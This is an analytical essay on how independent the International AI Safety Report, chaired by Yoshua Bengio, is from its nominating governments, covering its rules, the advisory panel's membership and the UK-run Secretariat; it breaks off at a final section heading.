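# Independence of the International AI Safety Report from its nominating governments

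## What is the International AI Safety Report, and what does it claim about its independence?

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a recurring review of research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. It describes what these systems can do, what risks they carry and what methods exist for managing those risks, but does not recommend policies. The UK government commissioned the Report in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired it since then. About thirty countries, the European Union (EU), the United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, nominate a panel that comments on drafts.

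Governments asked for the Report, choose some of its contributors and are among its main intended readers. Bengio and the UK government nonetheless describe it in strong terms as independent.

### Origin and editions

The Report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-nine countries, including the United States and China, took part, as did the EU. On 2 November the UK, as chair of the summit, announced that they had agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on frontier AI, a term for the most capable models. Governments therefore called for the Report to be independent before it had any writers or rules. The announcement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), already included much of the later design. The UK had commissioned Bengio, a winner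 of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, to chair the Report. A group of AI academics would support him, and a panel of country representatives would advise. The UK would set up the Secretariat. The Report would contain no policy or regulatory recommendations.

Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the Report was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Governments must approve the IPCC's summaries line by line before publication, but the Report has no such step.

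An interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024, in time for a second summit, in Seoul, and credits 75 experts. The first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), followed in January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris. It had 96 experts and the present name, and it describes itself as an "unprecedented effort". Two shorter "key updates" came later that year. The first, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), appeared in October, covered new capabilities, and explains that one publication a year had proved too slow for the field. The second, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November, according to the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025). The second full report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly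 before a summit in India, with "over 100" experts.

These headcounts include many people who did not write anything. The 96 people named in the January 2025 edition comprise 33 panel members, 32 senior advisers, and 31 people who led or did the drafting, including Bengio. The panel's share was larger in the interim report, at 32 of 75. So when the report is described as "the work of 96 experts", that number includes many people whom a government or an international organisation picked to comment on it.

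### Who does what

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (1 February 2024) contains the rules for producing the Report, known as the Principles and Procedures. They give the Chair the final decision on scope, writers and wording. Bengio has been Chair throughout. The UN's *Panel Members* shows that he now also co-chairs a separate 40-member scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa.

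The Chair appoints a writing team of researchers, mostly from universities and research institutes, to draft the text. The team had more than thirty members in 2026. The Chair also chooses the senior advisers, established figures who guide the writers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The nominees, one for each country or organisation, form the Expert Advisory Panel. Some are scientists and some are government officials. They comment on drafts and may have a remaining disagreement printed as a "differing view". The Secretariat, which runs the process, is based at both the UK AI Security Institute (a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. Outside reviewers from companies and civil society organisations also read a draft. In 2026 they included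 reviewers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation.

### The published claims

The report's oldest phrase for its independence is "complete independence". In the foreword to the interim report, Bengio thanked the UK government for its support and added that it had "agreed that the scientists writing this report should have complete independence". The January 2025 foreword repeats the sentence. It covers the scientists writing the report but not the nominees, and the UK is the only government it mentions as having agreed. This leaves open what the other nominating governments thought they were accepting. Bengio's 2026 foreword omits the sentence, but this matters little because the same edition has a paragraph headed "Independence" a few pages later.

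That paragraph uses another recurring claim, about "full discretion", which also dates from the interim report. The interim report and the January 2025 edition say that "the independent experts writing this report" collectively had full discretion over its content. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues give that discretion to "the independent writing team", under the leadership of the Chair. Both versions are reasonably clear about who was free to decide the content.

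Other descriptions of the 2026 edition are less precise. The executive summary includes the government nominees among the "over 100 independent experts" who gave guidance. The abstract of *International AI Safety Report 2026* on Bengio's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) mentions over 100 contributing experts and then gives full discretion to "these independent experts collectively". The press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), describes all of the more than 100 experts as authors. Taken literally, the abstract means that a group including government nominees controlled the text, which is nearly the opposite of the intended point. This is probably the result of careless summarizing, so the more careful claim, that the Chair and the writing team decided the content,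 is the one worth testing.

The UK government went further than Bengio. On its web page for the first full report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), it wrote, "There was no industry or government influence over the content." (The UK has since withdrawn the page, but only because the Report moved to its own website.) Discretion over the content does not rule out influence, because a writer who is free to reject a comment may still accept it, and the person who made the comment has then influenced the text. The same paragraph of the UK's page describes a review with input from industry and civil society, and adds that the Chair and writers took in feedback "where needed". This contradicts the UK's claim if "influence" has its ordinary meaning. The claim can be true only if the word means something like pressure, or a power to insist.

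Since October 2025 the editions have carried one more statement of this kind, that the Expert Advisory Panel "provided technical feedback only".

The disclaimer used from the interim report to the first key update says that the text "does not represent the views" of the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government that supported the work. In February 2026 this became "does not necessarily represent". The disclaimer is poor evidence of independence, because it also covers Bengio, the Chair, and the next lines give him "ultimate responsibility" for the whole text. A disclaimer like this mostly protects people from having the text quoted against them, which is useful to a government whether or not it had a hand in the wording.

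### Four things independence could mean

A report can be independent in one respect and dependent in another, so at least four questions need separate answers.

The UK government chose the Chair, who appoints the writing team and the senior advisers with advice from the Secretariat. Under the Principles and Procedures, government nominations alone determine who sits on the panel.

The Chair formally controls the report's wording, after hearing from the panel. In an outside assessment from August 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues agree that the Chair had full editorial control, but add that the UK established the procedures unilaterally. The UK government says the Chair and the panel agreed on the procedures. These accounts can both be true if the UK wrote the procedures and the Chair and panel accepted them.

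It is less clear who sets the scope. The Chair also has the final say on this, but the governments at Bletchley Park had limited the subject to frontier AI and excluded policy recommendations before the Chair decided anything. In the interim report, Bengio also thanks the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope". The 2026 edition narrows the subject further, to what it calls emerging risks, which are those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. This change followed "extensive consultation" and removed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Scope matters because a government doesn't have to dispute unwelcome findings on a topic that the report leaves out.

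The UK provides the report's Secretariat, and in January 2025 it committed to continue doing so until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home. The UK state also holds Crown copyright in every edition from 2024 to 2026, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them.

"Complete independence" and "full discretion" are most naturally read as claims about control over the Report's wording. They could be entirely true even if governments held considerable power over appointments, scope and staff. This arrangement is not unusual. For example, a state appoints judges and pays their salaries, but in a well-run country it does not write their judgments. The Chair's final say over the wording therefore doesn't settle whether the Report is independent.

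### Consensus, and two ways of losing it

Scientific consensus here means agreement among researchers that is best explained by shared evidence. Researchers can also agree because they have the same bias or the same opponent, but such agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Agreement among governments is different again, since a government may accept or refuse a sentence for reasons unrelated to its truth. The Principles and Procedures use "consensus" for agreement among researchers and among governments. Authors are to state where "expert consensus" exists in the research community, and the Chair and Secretariat are to work towards consensus among the members of the panel.

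A text is a lowest common denominator when its authors have cut it down to what every party will accept. Suppose the evidence supported the sentence "AI will probably displace many clerical workers within five years". One government objects to "probably", another to "many", and a third to giving any date. Each objection may have looked small, but together they reduce the sentence to "AI may affect clerical work", which all of them can sign but readers already knew.

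Anticipatory softening weakens the text as government objections would, but without any government asking for a change. Writers who expect a strong sentence to cause trouble write a weaker one in the first draft, so there is no government comment on record. The Chair's final authority does not protect against this, because the Chair may be the one softening the text. Anticipatory softening is also very hard to distinguish from honest caution, because much of the evidence on AI risk is thin and a careful scientist free of government influence would often write "may" as well.

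### The question and its two answers

The central question about the Report is whether it presents what the scientific evidence supports or only what its nominating governments will accept.

On one view, the report is a scientific assessment that governments sponsor. Governments started it and help run it, and their nominees review the drafts as any other reviewer would. Researchers write the report, and a researcher decides its content. A nominee who still disagrees at the end can have the disagreement printed but cannot have the disputed sentence removed. On this view, any caution in the text comes from the state of the evidence.

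The other answer is that the Report's independence should be judged by governments' wider influence over it, rather than by formal control of the wording. Governments chose the Chair, set the scope, ruled out recommendations, filled the panel and supplied much of the staff, and the Report has value only if they keep supporting and reading it. Authors who know this have reason to write a text that governments will accept, even if the rules let them write something else.

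Pouget and colleagues describe a trade-off that any single institution is likely to face. Scientists working alone may produce a rigorous assessment that governments feel free to ignore. Involving policymakers in the drafting makes them more likely to accept the findings, but it is slower, and political interests may dilute them. Pouget and colleagues think the risk of dilution is greatest where uncertainty is greatest, such as in estimates of how likely a future scenario is, and much of the Report's subject is of this kind.

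## What can a nominating government do to the text, and who decides?

Under the UK government's Principles and Procedures, a nominating government can object to a sentence in the Report but cannot remove it. Bengio makes the final decision as Chair, and the document sets out the steps between the objection and that decision.

To see how the rules work, suppose a draft contains the sentence from the earlier example, "AI will probably displace many clerical workers within five years", and one nominating country earns much of its export income from call centres and back-office work. Its government would prefer that foreign clients not read this. Suppose also that the studies behind the sentence are decent but few, so a reasonable economist could defend either "probably" or "may".

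### One objection, from nomination to publication

A government's influence begins with its choice of nominee. Paragraph 23 sets no qualifications for nominees, and the rules give the Chair, Bengio, no say over the choice. The government can therefore send a labour economist or a trade ministry official, and Bengio has to work with either. It can also replace its nominee later, since paragraph 25 calls for a review of the membership after each AI Safety Summit. The UK's July 2025 list of the panel advising Bengio has a different US nominee from January's and shows the Australian and Philippine seats as vacant.

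Suppose the government nominates the trade official. The official can first influence the report before drafting begins, because the panel advises the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, on scope. The official suggests leaving labour markets to other bodies, and Bengio declines.

The panel, chaired by Bengio, must meet at least twice while each report is being written to give feedback on drafts. At one of these meetings, the official asks to change "probably" to "may", arguing that most of the forecasts come from rich countries. The rules don't provide for votes, so the number of nominees who want the change makes no formal difference, although thirty would be much harder to ignore than one.

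The Secretariat then collates the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. Its staff have no authority under the rules to accept or reject a comment, but their work involves some discretion. For example, merging five complaints about job forecasts into one line makes them easier to dismiss than listing all five.

Under paragraph 31, the Chair and the Secretariat then "will work to reach consensus" among the nominees. The nominees have no such duty, so the official can keep repeating the objection while Bengio has to keep looking for an answer. He might persuade the official with the studies, or decide that the official has a point about rich countries and limit the sentence to them, which would improve it. He might also accept "may" because the deadline is close and this is one comment among hundreds. Any of these would count as consensus under the rules, but only the last would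 be a political concession.

If the official and Bengio, the Chair, still disagree after the meetings, paragraph 32 gives Bengio the final decision on the substance and paragraph 17 gives him the final say on the wording, so he can keep "probably". The official cannot appeal to the UK government, the Secretariat or a majority of the panel.

Finally, the nominees receive a near-final version. The official sees that "probably" is still there and, under paragraph 33, may have a differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules do not specify who chooses between the two, how long the note may be or whether the Chair may reply to it. Placement matters because few readers reach an appendix, whereas a footnote is marked at the disputed sentence. In the interim report, Bengio put the differing views on a separate page after the conclusion, attributed by name to Ireland's nominee.

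No rule prevents Bengio from changing the word even at this late stage if the official agrees to drop the note. The right to a printed disagreement therefore also gives the official some leverage, but not much, because the note can at most embarrass the Chair.

Governments do not have to approve, sign or adopt the text, as they must with the IPCC's summaries. A disputed sentence can be published with a qualifier such as "probably" and perhaps a footnote objecting to it. A government that is still unhappy can criticise the Report in public or decline to nominate anyone next time. The United States is no longer among the nominating countries listed in the second full report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

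### What unanimity would do to the text

The absence of an approval step matters a great deal because so many governments are involved. Bengio and colleagues count 32 nominators for the 2026 edition: 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. As an illustration with invented probabilities, suppose that each nominator independently objects to a given sentence with probability *p*, and that a single objection is enough to remove it. The sentence then survives with probability (1 − *p*)^32, which is 52% if *p* is 2% and 19% if *p* is 5%.

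If each of 32 nominators could strike out any sentence they objected to, and each independently objected to only one in fifty, together they would remove nearly half the text. A ten-sentence paragraph would have about a 1 in 640 chance of remaining intact.

Nobody has measured *p* for the Report, and real objections would not be independent. Governments with similar interests would tend to object to the same sentences, so more of the text would survive than the formula implies. But the sentences lost would then be the ones policymakers most need. Several governments might object to a sentence about job losses or their own companies' safety records, while hardly any would object to a description of how developers train a language model.

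Governments might also agree to weaken a sentence instead of striking it out. Suppose that a claim's strength can range from 0 (no content) to 100 (as strong as anyone would want), and that each of the 32 nominators has a maximum strength it will accept, drawn at random from that range. Under unanimity, the text can be no stronger than the lowest of the 32 limits, which on average is about 3. If a two-thirds majority were enough, 22 nominators would have to accept the wording, and the maximum strength would average about 33. Unanimity produces a lowest common denominator set by the most reluctant government, and adding a member to the panel can lower it but never raise it.

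Under the Report's actual rules, the wording can be as strong as Bengio thinks the evidence allows, whatever the 32 limits are.

### What the Chair's final say does not prevent

An objection can create problems for the Chair even if it cannot block a sentence. Answering it takes time, and it may end in a printed disagreement or use up goodwill that the Report needs. According to the July 2025 description of the panel, its members "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", and a nominee who has just lost an argument is less likely to do so enthusiastically.

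The Chair's final say protects the text only if he is willing to use it, as the earlier formula shows. Suppose again that each nominator objects to 2% of sentences. A sentence survives unchanged 94% of the time if the Chair gives way to only one objection in ten, and 72% of the time if he gives way to half. If he gives way to all of them, which breaks no rule, the figure falls to 52%, the same as under unanimity.

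The rules cover only open disagreements, so they do not apply when a writer softens a claim in anticipation of objections. If the researcher drafting the sentence on clerical workers remembers complaints about job forecasts in the last edition and writes "may" from the start, there is no disagreement for Bengio to settle.

The rules may slightly encourage softening the text. Paragraph 30 asks the Secretariat to advise the Chair on making the Report "suitable for a policy audience". This will usually mean shorter sentences and less jargon, but it could also mean fewer sentences that a minister would resent, and the two kinds of advice can be hard to separate.

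There is no direct evidence that anticipatory softening has shaped the Report, and there are reasons to think it has limits. Most of the writers are researchers whose colleagues would notice if a finding had become too weak. Senior advisers and outside reviewers also read drafts and can push for stronger wording. In 2024 Bengio published the interim report even though Ireland's nominee found its tone "excessively negative", so the prospect of a printed complaint did not always lead to softer text. But none of this rules out smaller adjustments, such as adding "may" or "some", that nobody outside the writing team would recognise as political.

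### Who made the rules

Pouget and colleagues say the UK alone gave the Chair this authority, while the UK government attributes it to an agreement between the Chair and the panel. The dates support Pouget and colleagues, at least on who drafted the principles. Ministers announced the panel and its guiding principles together on 1 February 2024, in a press release titled *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, which said the panel's members would "now set to work". The members could have agreed to the principles before their work publicly began, if the UK had sent the nominees a draft in private. They could also have agreed at a later meeting, but the text was already public by then, and the UK has logged no change to it since.

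Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, one of Pouget's co-authors, was on the interim report's writing team, although, according to a note in the paper, its many authors do not necessarily agree with every point. Most likely, the UK wrote the rules and the nominees accepted them. Bengio probably had a say as well, since he has written that the UK's agreement to the writers' independence was important to him.

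The UK's drafting of the rules may well have made the Report more independent of the other governments. Thirty governments negotiating the rules together could easily have reserved an approval step for themselves. But the UK's drafting also means that the Chair's authority rests on a document that one government wrote and might be able to rewrite. The agreement that the UK describes covers the nominees, not the governments that nominated them, so it is no evidence that the other governments ever promised to accept the Chair's decisions.

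The rules also contain no procedure for appointing or removing a Chair. The UK commissioned Bengio in 2023, and in January 2025 it announced that he would continue "for 2025" when describing what it had agreed with the participating countries. A government with no power over the text may therefore have some say in who decides the text of the next edition. This influence is slow and imprecise, but it would give a Chair who wanted to stay on a reason to keep the main sponsors content. Nothing on record suggests that Bengio has acted on such a motive.

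### Whether the 2024 rules still apply

The Principles and Procedures were temporary. Under paragraph 15, the sections on organisation and disputes apply to "the first two iterations of the first report", which became the interim report of May 2024 and the full report of January 2025. Paragraph 14 calls for a review and an update before any further reports, so the original text does not cover the two key updates of 2025 or the second full report.

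The UK's page on the rules by which the panel advises Bengio shows no revision of those rules. Its log up to July 2025 lists only the page's first publication and a new list of members. The page already refers to the second full report and still presents the Principles and Procedures as the way the panel works, so the UK seems to have treated the old rules as current in mid-2025, regardless of their wording. The Report has since moved to its own website, where the UK says it will publish updates, so a later revision might not appear in the UK's log.

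According to the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues, external specialists review early drafts, and a consolidated draft then goes to the panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writing team and the Chair consider the feedback and "incorporate it where appropriate". The edition's disclaimer still gives the Chair ultimate responsibility for the Report.

This one-paragraph account omits three parts of the 2024 procedure, all of which favoured the nominees: the duty to seek consensus, the near-final draft and the right to a printed differing view. They may have continued in practice and been left out for brevity. But a nominee who wanted a differing view printed in 2026 would have had to rely on custom or on rules that had formally expired, while the Chair's authority is still set out in writing. On paper, governments have fewer rights over the text than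 they had in 2024.

### How the description of the panel changed

The published descriptions of the panel have also become more modest. In the February 2024 press release, Bengio said that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration "will all have a hand in its writing". The UK government's page for the interim report described the work as "overseen by" the panel. Taken literally, both descriptions imply far more power than the rules gave governments. They were probably worded this way because the project was launching and the organisers wanted governments to feel that it was theirs.

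The January 2025 edition lists every panel member's name and employer, and in it Bengio introduces the panel as "nominated by the governments" of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The first key update, published in the UK government's research series in October 2025, describes the panel's role as giving "technical feedback only". The January edition has no comparable statement. The update adds that neither the Report nor the panel endorses any particular policy or regulatory approach. The second key update, also under UK government copyright, repeated both statements in November and was the first edition to carry the softer disclaimer.

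The 2026 edition keeps the wording on technical feedback. It lists the nominating countries and organisations but no longer prints the nominees' names, referring readers to the Report's website instead. On the day of publication, however, the Office of the Chair described the Report as "backed by" the panel, which sounds like more than technical feedback.

There is little sign that the panel's powers changed in October 2025, since the 2024 rules had already limited it to advice and feedback. The new sentence looks more like protection for the nominating governments, which can now cite it if someone at home asks whether they endorsed a finding. That is a legitimate use, but it makes the sentence weak evidence about the governments' influence on the report.

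The word "only" is also doubtful, since the panel helped shape the scope of the interim report and may have helped narrow the scope of the 2026 edition.

Even a strict limit to technical feedback would not keep politics out. The trade official's request to replace "probably" with "may" is a technical comment because it concerns the strength of the evidence. The official could word it the same way whether the motive was scientific caution or concern for the call-centre industry.

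### What outsiders can check

Readers could judge such requests better if they could see them. The Principles and Procedures call for a process that is "open and publicly known", subject to government confidentiality and security classification. But they do not require anyone to publish the panel's comments or the writers' replies, and apparently nobody has. None of the three main editions lists an annex of comments in its contents, and the UK's page for the January 2025 edition offers only the report and translations of its executive summary. The only trace of the panel's review in these editions is the interim report's page of differing views.

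As a result, nobody outside the process can say how many comments governments' nominees made, what share the Chair accepted, or whether some countries had a larger share accepted than others. If the sentence about clerical workers were published with "may" in it, a reader could not tell whether the official had produced a good study or had just persisted until the Chair gave in. For the same reason, outsiders cannot check the UK government's statement that there was no government influence over the content.

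Publishing the comments and replies would settle much of this, but it would also make some nominees more guarded. Outsiders would still need the writers' earliest drafts, or candid accounts from the writers themselves, to tell whether they had softened the text in anticipation of objections.

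## How close are the panel and the Secretariat to governments?

Outsiders cannot read the nominees' comments, but they can find out who most of the nominees work for, which gives a rough idea of whose interests a comment might reflect. Professors can usually contradict a minister in public without losing their jobs, but ministry officials usually can't, and they may need a superior's approval before sending any comments.

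### Who employs the nominees

In the first full report, Bengio printed an employer or post beside each of the 33 nominees, and the UK government's July 2025 list adds job titles. Most nominees fit one of four groups:

- Serving officials work for ministries, other central government offices or the three international organisations.
- Agency staff work for public bodies outside the ministries, such as regulators and research funders.
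- Researchers work for universities or research institutes, including state-owned ones.
- Company employees work for businesses.

Four nominees fit none of these groups well, because their organisations fall between the state and research or industry. Haroon Sheikh, for instance, is a senior research fellow at the Netherlands' Scientific Council for Government Policy, which does research to advise the government. The other three are the nominees of Indonesia, Rwanda and Ukraine.

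| Group | January 2025 | July 2025 | February 2026 | Nominated by (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving officials | 14 | 14 | 12 | Canada, EU, France, Italy, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, OECD, Switzerland, Türkiye, UAE, UK, UN, US |
| Agency staff | 4 | 4 | 4 | Ireland, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Singapore |
| Researchers | 8 | 7 | 8 | Australia, Brazil, Chile, China, Germany, India, South Korea, Spain |
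| Company employees | 3 | 2 | 2 | Japan, Mexico, Philippines |
| In-between bodies | 4 | 4 | 4 | Indonesia, Netherlands, Rwanda, Ukraine |
| Employer unknown | 0 | 0 | 2 | |
| Total | 33 | 31 | 32 | |

The July 2025 list describes South Korea's nominee, Kyoung Mu Lee, as technical adviser to the minister of communications, the same title it gives Nigeria's nominee. This is almost certainly a copying error. Six months earlier Bengio had listed Lee in the engineering department of Seoul National University, so Lee counts as a researcher.

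The 2026 figures are less certain because the author list that Bengio and colleagues posted with the second full report on 24 February 2026 gives names but no employers. Twenty-eight of the 32 nominees listed were already on the panel in July 2025, and the count assumes that none had changed jobs. Of the four new nominees, Liming Zhu is a research director at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, according to the Australian government. Leandro Angelo Aguirre is a lawyer and Deputy Commissioner of the Philippines' National Privacy Commission. The other two, Jonathan Collas and Aoife McLysaght, must by elimination be the nominees of France and Ireland.

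Officials and agency staff held 18 of 33 seats in January 2025 (55%), 18 of the 31 filled seats in July (58%) and 16 to 18 of 32 in 2026 (50% to 56%). If the four in-between bodies count as part of the state, the share rises to about two-thirds. Researchers held roughly a quarter of the seats throughout. Leaving out the international organisations, which sent their own staff, changes little. Half of the 30 countries in January 2025 had nominated an official or an agency employee.

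Under the same rules, nobody on the writing team for the January 2025 edition worked for a ministry or state agency, and only one of the 33 writers in 2026 did. She is Nicole Wheeler, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds research. This is better evidence of independence than any of the published claims about it, because readers can check each writer's employer. Descriptions that merge the panel and the writing team are therefore unfair to the Report. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) describes all 96 experts as nominated by countries and international organisations, and the 2026 author list credits the 32 nominees as authors too.

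### Professors, diplomats and lawyers

Nominees in the same group can have very different jobs. India's nominee, Balaraman Ravindran, is a professor of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and would be a plausible reviewer for any journal in the field. Türkiye's nominee, Ahmet Halit Hatip, is the director general for European Union and foreign relations at the Ministry of Industry and Technology. That is a job in international negotiation, so Hatip will presumably read a draft partly for what it means for Türkiye's dealings with other countries.

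Japan chose Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony Group. Kitano is technically qualified, but Sony has a commercial stake in how governments treat AI. One of its executives now reviews the report as Japan's panel member, while other companies comment through a separate industry review.

The first US nominee, Saif Khan, advised the Secretary of Commerce on critical and emerging technologies, according to ELLIS Alicante's *Nuria Oliver joins International Scientific Expert Advisory Panel on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), an announcement by the Spanish nominee's research institute. By July 2025 the US nominee was a lawyer, Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department. A government lawyer may be very good at spotting a sentence that could embarrass or bind the government, but that is a different skill from judging whether the evidence supports it. By 2026 the US had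 no nominee.

An employer is still an imperfect guide to independence. Three of the 14 officials in July 2025, those of Canada, New Zealand and the UK, were chief science advisers, whose job is to bring scientific evidence into government. China's nominee, Yi Zeng, counts as a researcher because he is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But the academy is a state institution, and a Chinese professor who publicly contradicts the government runs a greater risk than a Chilean or Spanish one. We also can't tell from a university post why a government picked that professor, since a ministry that wanted a sceptic about AI risk, or an enthusiast, could find one with excellent publications.

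Turnover on the panel is better evidence of whether nominees serve as individuals. Between January and July 2025, four nominators (Kenya, the UAE, the OECD and the US) replaced one official with another, and in three cases the successor came from the same ministry, department or directorate. No government replaced one researcher with another, although Australia's seat, which a professor had held, fell vacant. The seats held by officials seem to belong to their offices, so whoever next takes the job receives the drafts. This fits the Principles and Procedures, which call the nominees "nominated representatives".

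### Reviewer and messenger

The UK asks nominees to promote the Report's findings in their own countries, whereas a scientist who reviews a journal article has no further duties once the review is in. This is sensible for a government that wants its ministers to read the Report, since an official in Nairobi or Wellington knows whom to send it to. But it gives nominees a second reason to comment on a draft, because a nominee who will have to present the findings to a minister in February has some interest, in October, in making them easy to present.

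Ireland's nominee until at least July 2025 was Ciarán Seoighe, then deputy head of Research Ireland, the state's research funding agency. The Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid 'late scramble' on safety* called him "the Irish representative". In Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025), he said he had acted as a conduit between the Report and Ireland's AI experts, and named Barry O'Sullivan of University College Cork, Susan Leavy of University College Dublin and Alan Smeaton of Dublin City University among them. He also called the Report's perspective purely scientific, while acknowledging that government and industry groups had given feedback.

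On this account, the employers listed in the table can make the panel look closer to governments than it is. Some of the comments submitted under an agency official's name were the work of university researchers, and would have been much the same if Ireland had nominated one of them. The table can also make the panel look more independent than it is, because the rules don't stop a ministry from sending its own comments through the professor it nominated.

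Leavy's role shows how close the groups can be in a small country. Seoighe said that Leavy became part of the core writing group. Both full reports list Leavy as a senior adviser, and the Chair appoints senior advisers. Nothing suggests that Ireland arranged this, and an AI ethicist is an obvious choice. Still, one person could submit comments through her government's nominee while also advising the writers who received them.

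### One government with five roles

Most countries' only link to the Report is their nominee, but the UK has at least five links. It commissioned the Report, chose the Chair, nominates a panel member, houses most of the Secretariat and owns the copyright.

A single ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), combined these roles. In the January 2025 edition, the UK's nominee was Chris Johnson, DSIT's chief scientific adviser. The AI Safety Institute, which supplied most of the Secretariat, was part of DSIT. The DSIT minister, Peter Kyle, signed one of the forewords, and the edition has a DSIT research series number and gives a DSIT email address for questions. The other governments together had 29 nominees and a share in Kyle's foreword, which France's AI minister co-signed because France was hosting the next summit.

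The department therefore both reviewed the text and employed the people who sorted the reviews. Nobody has reported that Johnson's comments received special treatment. But a Secretariat employee deciding how prominently to present a comment from the department's chief scientific adviser would know that it came from a senior colleague, which would give it more weight than a comment from Chile.

The institute also does work of its own. In March 2026 a UK minister described it in the House of Lords as the first "state-backed" organisation of its kind (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A 2025 letter from the UK government to Parliament says that it works with the Home Office on crime and security, with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory on the dual-use capabilities of AI, and with the National Cyber Security Centre. So the body that administers the Report also researches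 several of the risks the Report assesses, on behalf of a government that must decide how to respond to them.

Any resulting bias could make the report's wording either softer or stronger. Governments with large AI industries may prefer mild language about risk, but a security institute has some reason to prefer strong language about cyberattacks and biological weapons, because such findings justify its budget. Closeness to the UK could therefore make parts of the text more alarming than the evidence warrants. This worry and the opposite one, that the text is too mild, are both speculative, and the Secretariat's structure gives equal grounds for each.

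### What the Secretariat does

The institute says on its website that it "coordinated" the interim report. The UK government's Principles and Procedures show that coordination can involve many duties. The Secretariat forms the panel with the governments concerned, manages the recruitment of the writers and advises the Chair on whom to choose. Once there are drafts, it convenes the panel, collates the comments, coordinates the edits and advises the Chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. It is also responsible for quality and for meeting the deadline. Its role under paragraph 29 includes advising the Chair "in all their duties".

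None of these tasks includes a decision about the text, but advice and preparation can settle much of a decision before it reaches the person who formally makes it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that during recruitment the Secretariat finds 100 suitable researchers for 30 places and gives the Chair a shortlist of 45. The Chair makes all 30 appointments, but the Secretariat has made 55 of the 70 rejections. If the Secretariat had left out everyone who had harshly criticised the UK's AI policy, the Chair might never notice.

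In practice Bengio is unusually hard to steer in this way. He has worked in the field for decades, knows many of the candidates or their supervisors, and can add anyone he likes to a list. In the January 2025 edition his scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, was also at Mila, and the lead writer, Daniel Privitera, came from the KIRA Center, which is not part of any government. That edition listed DSIT as the contact for general enquiries and the scientific lead as the contact for questions about the content. This suggests that officials did run the process while researchers answered for the substance, as the rules set out. In 2026 the post of scientific lead no longer existed, and all enquiries went to the DSIT address. Under the same rules, a Chair who knew the field less well or had less time would depend on the Secretariat much more.

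Mila's share of the Secretariat has also grown, from two of the ten staff (20%) in January 2025 to five of the fourteen (36%) that Bengio and colleagues list in 2026. Both of the original Mila staff were still there in 2026, compared with three of the eight from the UK institute, so Mila's staff may also know more about the Secretariat's past work than their numbers suggest. But the UK still supplied nearly two-thirds of the names, and the lists don't show who was senior or who worked full time. Mila also has ties to government, since Bengio holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair there, which Canada's national AI strategy funds. Still, a Canadian research institute has no obvious reason to protect the UK's interests, and staff from Bengio's own institute can tell him if they think the UK government is managing him.

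Ireland had objected to the treatment of human rights in earlier drafts, and Seoighe, a nominee, said in his interview that "the team in the UK" had addressed this in later versions. Most of the Secretariat was in the UK, but most of the writers were not. His remark is consistent with a process in which nominees dealt mainly with the Secretariat and saw little of the researchers who changed the text, though he may have been using a convenient name for everyone involved.

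The Report's staff and its assessors also appear to overlap. Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis led a 2024 paper that described the Report's scope as narrow and its set of stakeholders as limited. A Claire Dennis was listed among the UK institute's Secretariat staff in January 2025. If this is the same person, as seems likely, the Secretariat hired one of the Report's better-informed critics. That is to its credit, but it leaves very few people who know the process well and have never worked in it.

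### Money and declared interests

The UK's contribution is usually called "operational support". Bengio uses the phrase when thanking the UK government in the January 2025 foreword, and a minister used it in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee. Neither gives a figure. At a minimum, the UK pays the eight or nine people it supplies to the Secretariat.

A funder of this kind has little power over an edition that is nearly finished. If it withdrew support a month before publication over a sentence about job losses, the scandal would do far more damage than the sentence. It has power mainly between editions, when it can fund another one, fund a smaller one or stop, and no rule requires it to give a reason.

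The Principles and Procedures address conflicts of interest in half a sentence of paragraph 7, under which reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". The rules do not require contributors to declare shares, grants or consultancies, or to step aside from any topic. The January 2025 edition met the transparency requirement mainly by listing contributors' employers. It also carefully recorded moves into industry, noting that Pascale Fung had served as a senior adviser before joining Meta.

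An affiliation is probably enough disclosure for a serving official, since it names the ministry the person works for. It is much less informative for professors, who may advise a ministry or hold a large government grant while their entry shows only a university. The rules also mention only the interests of individuals, not those of the institution that runs the process, so they do not address the UK's several roles.

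### The search for a permanent home

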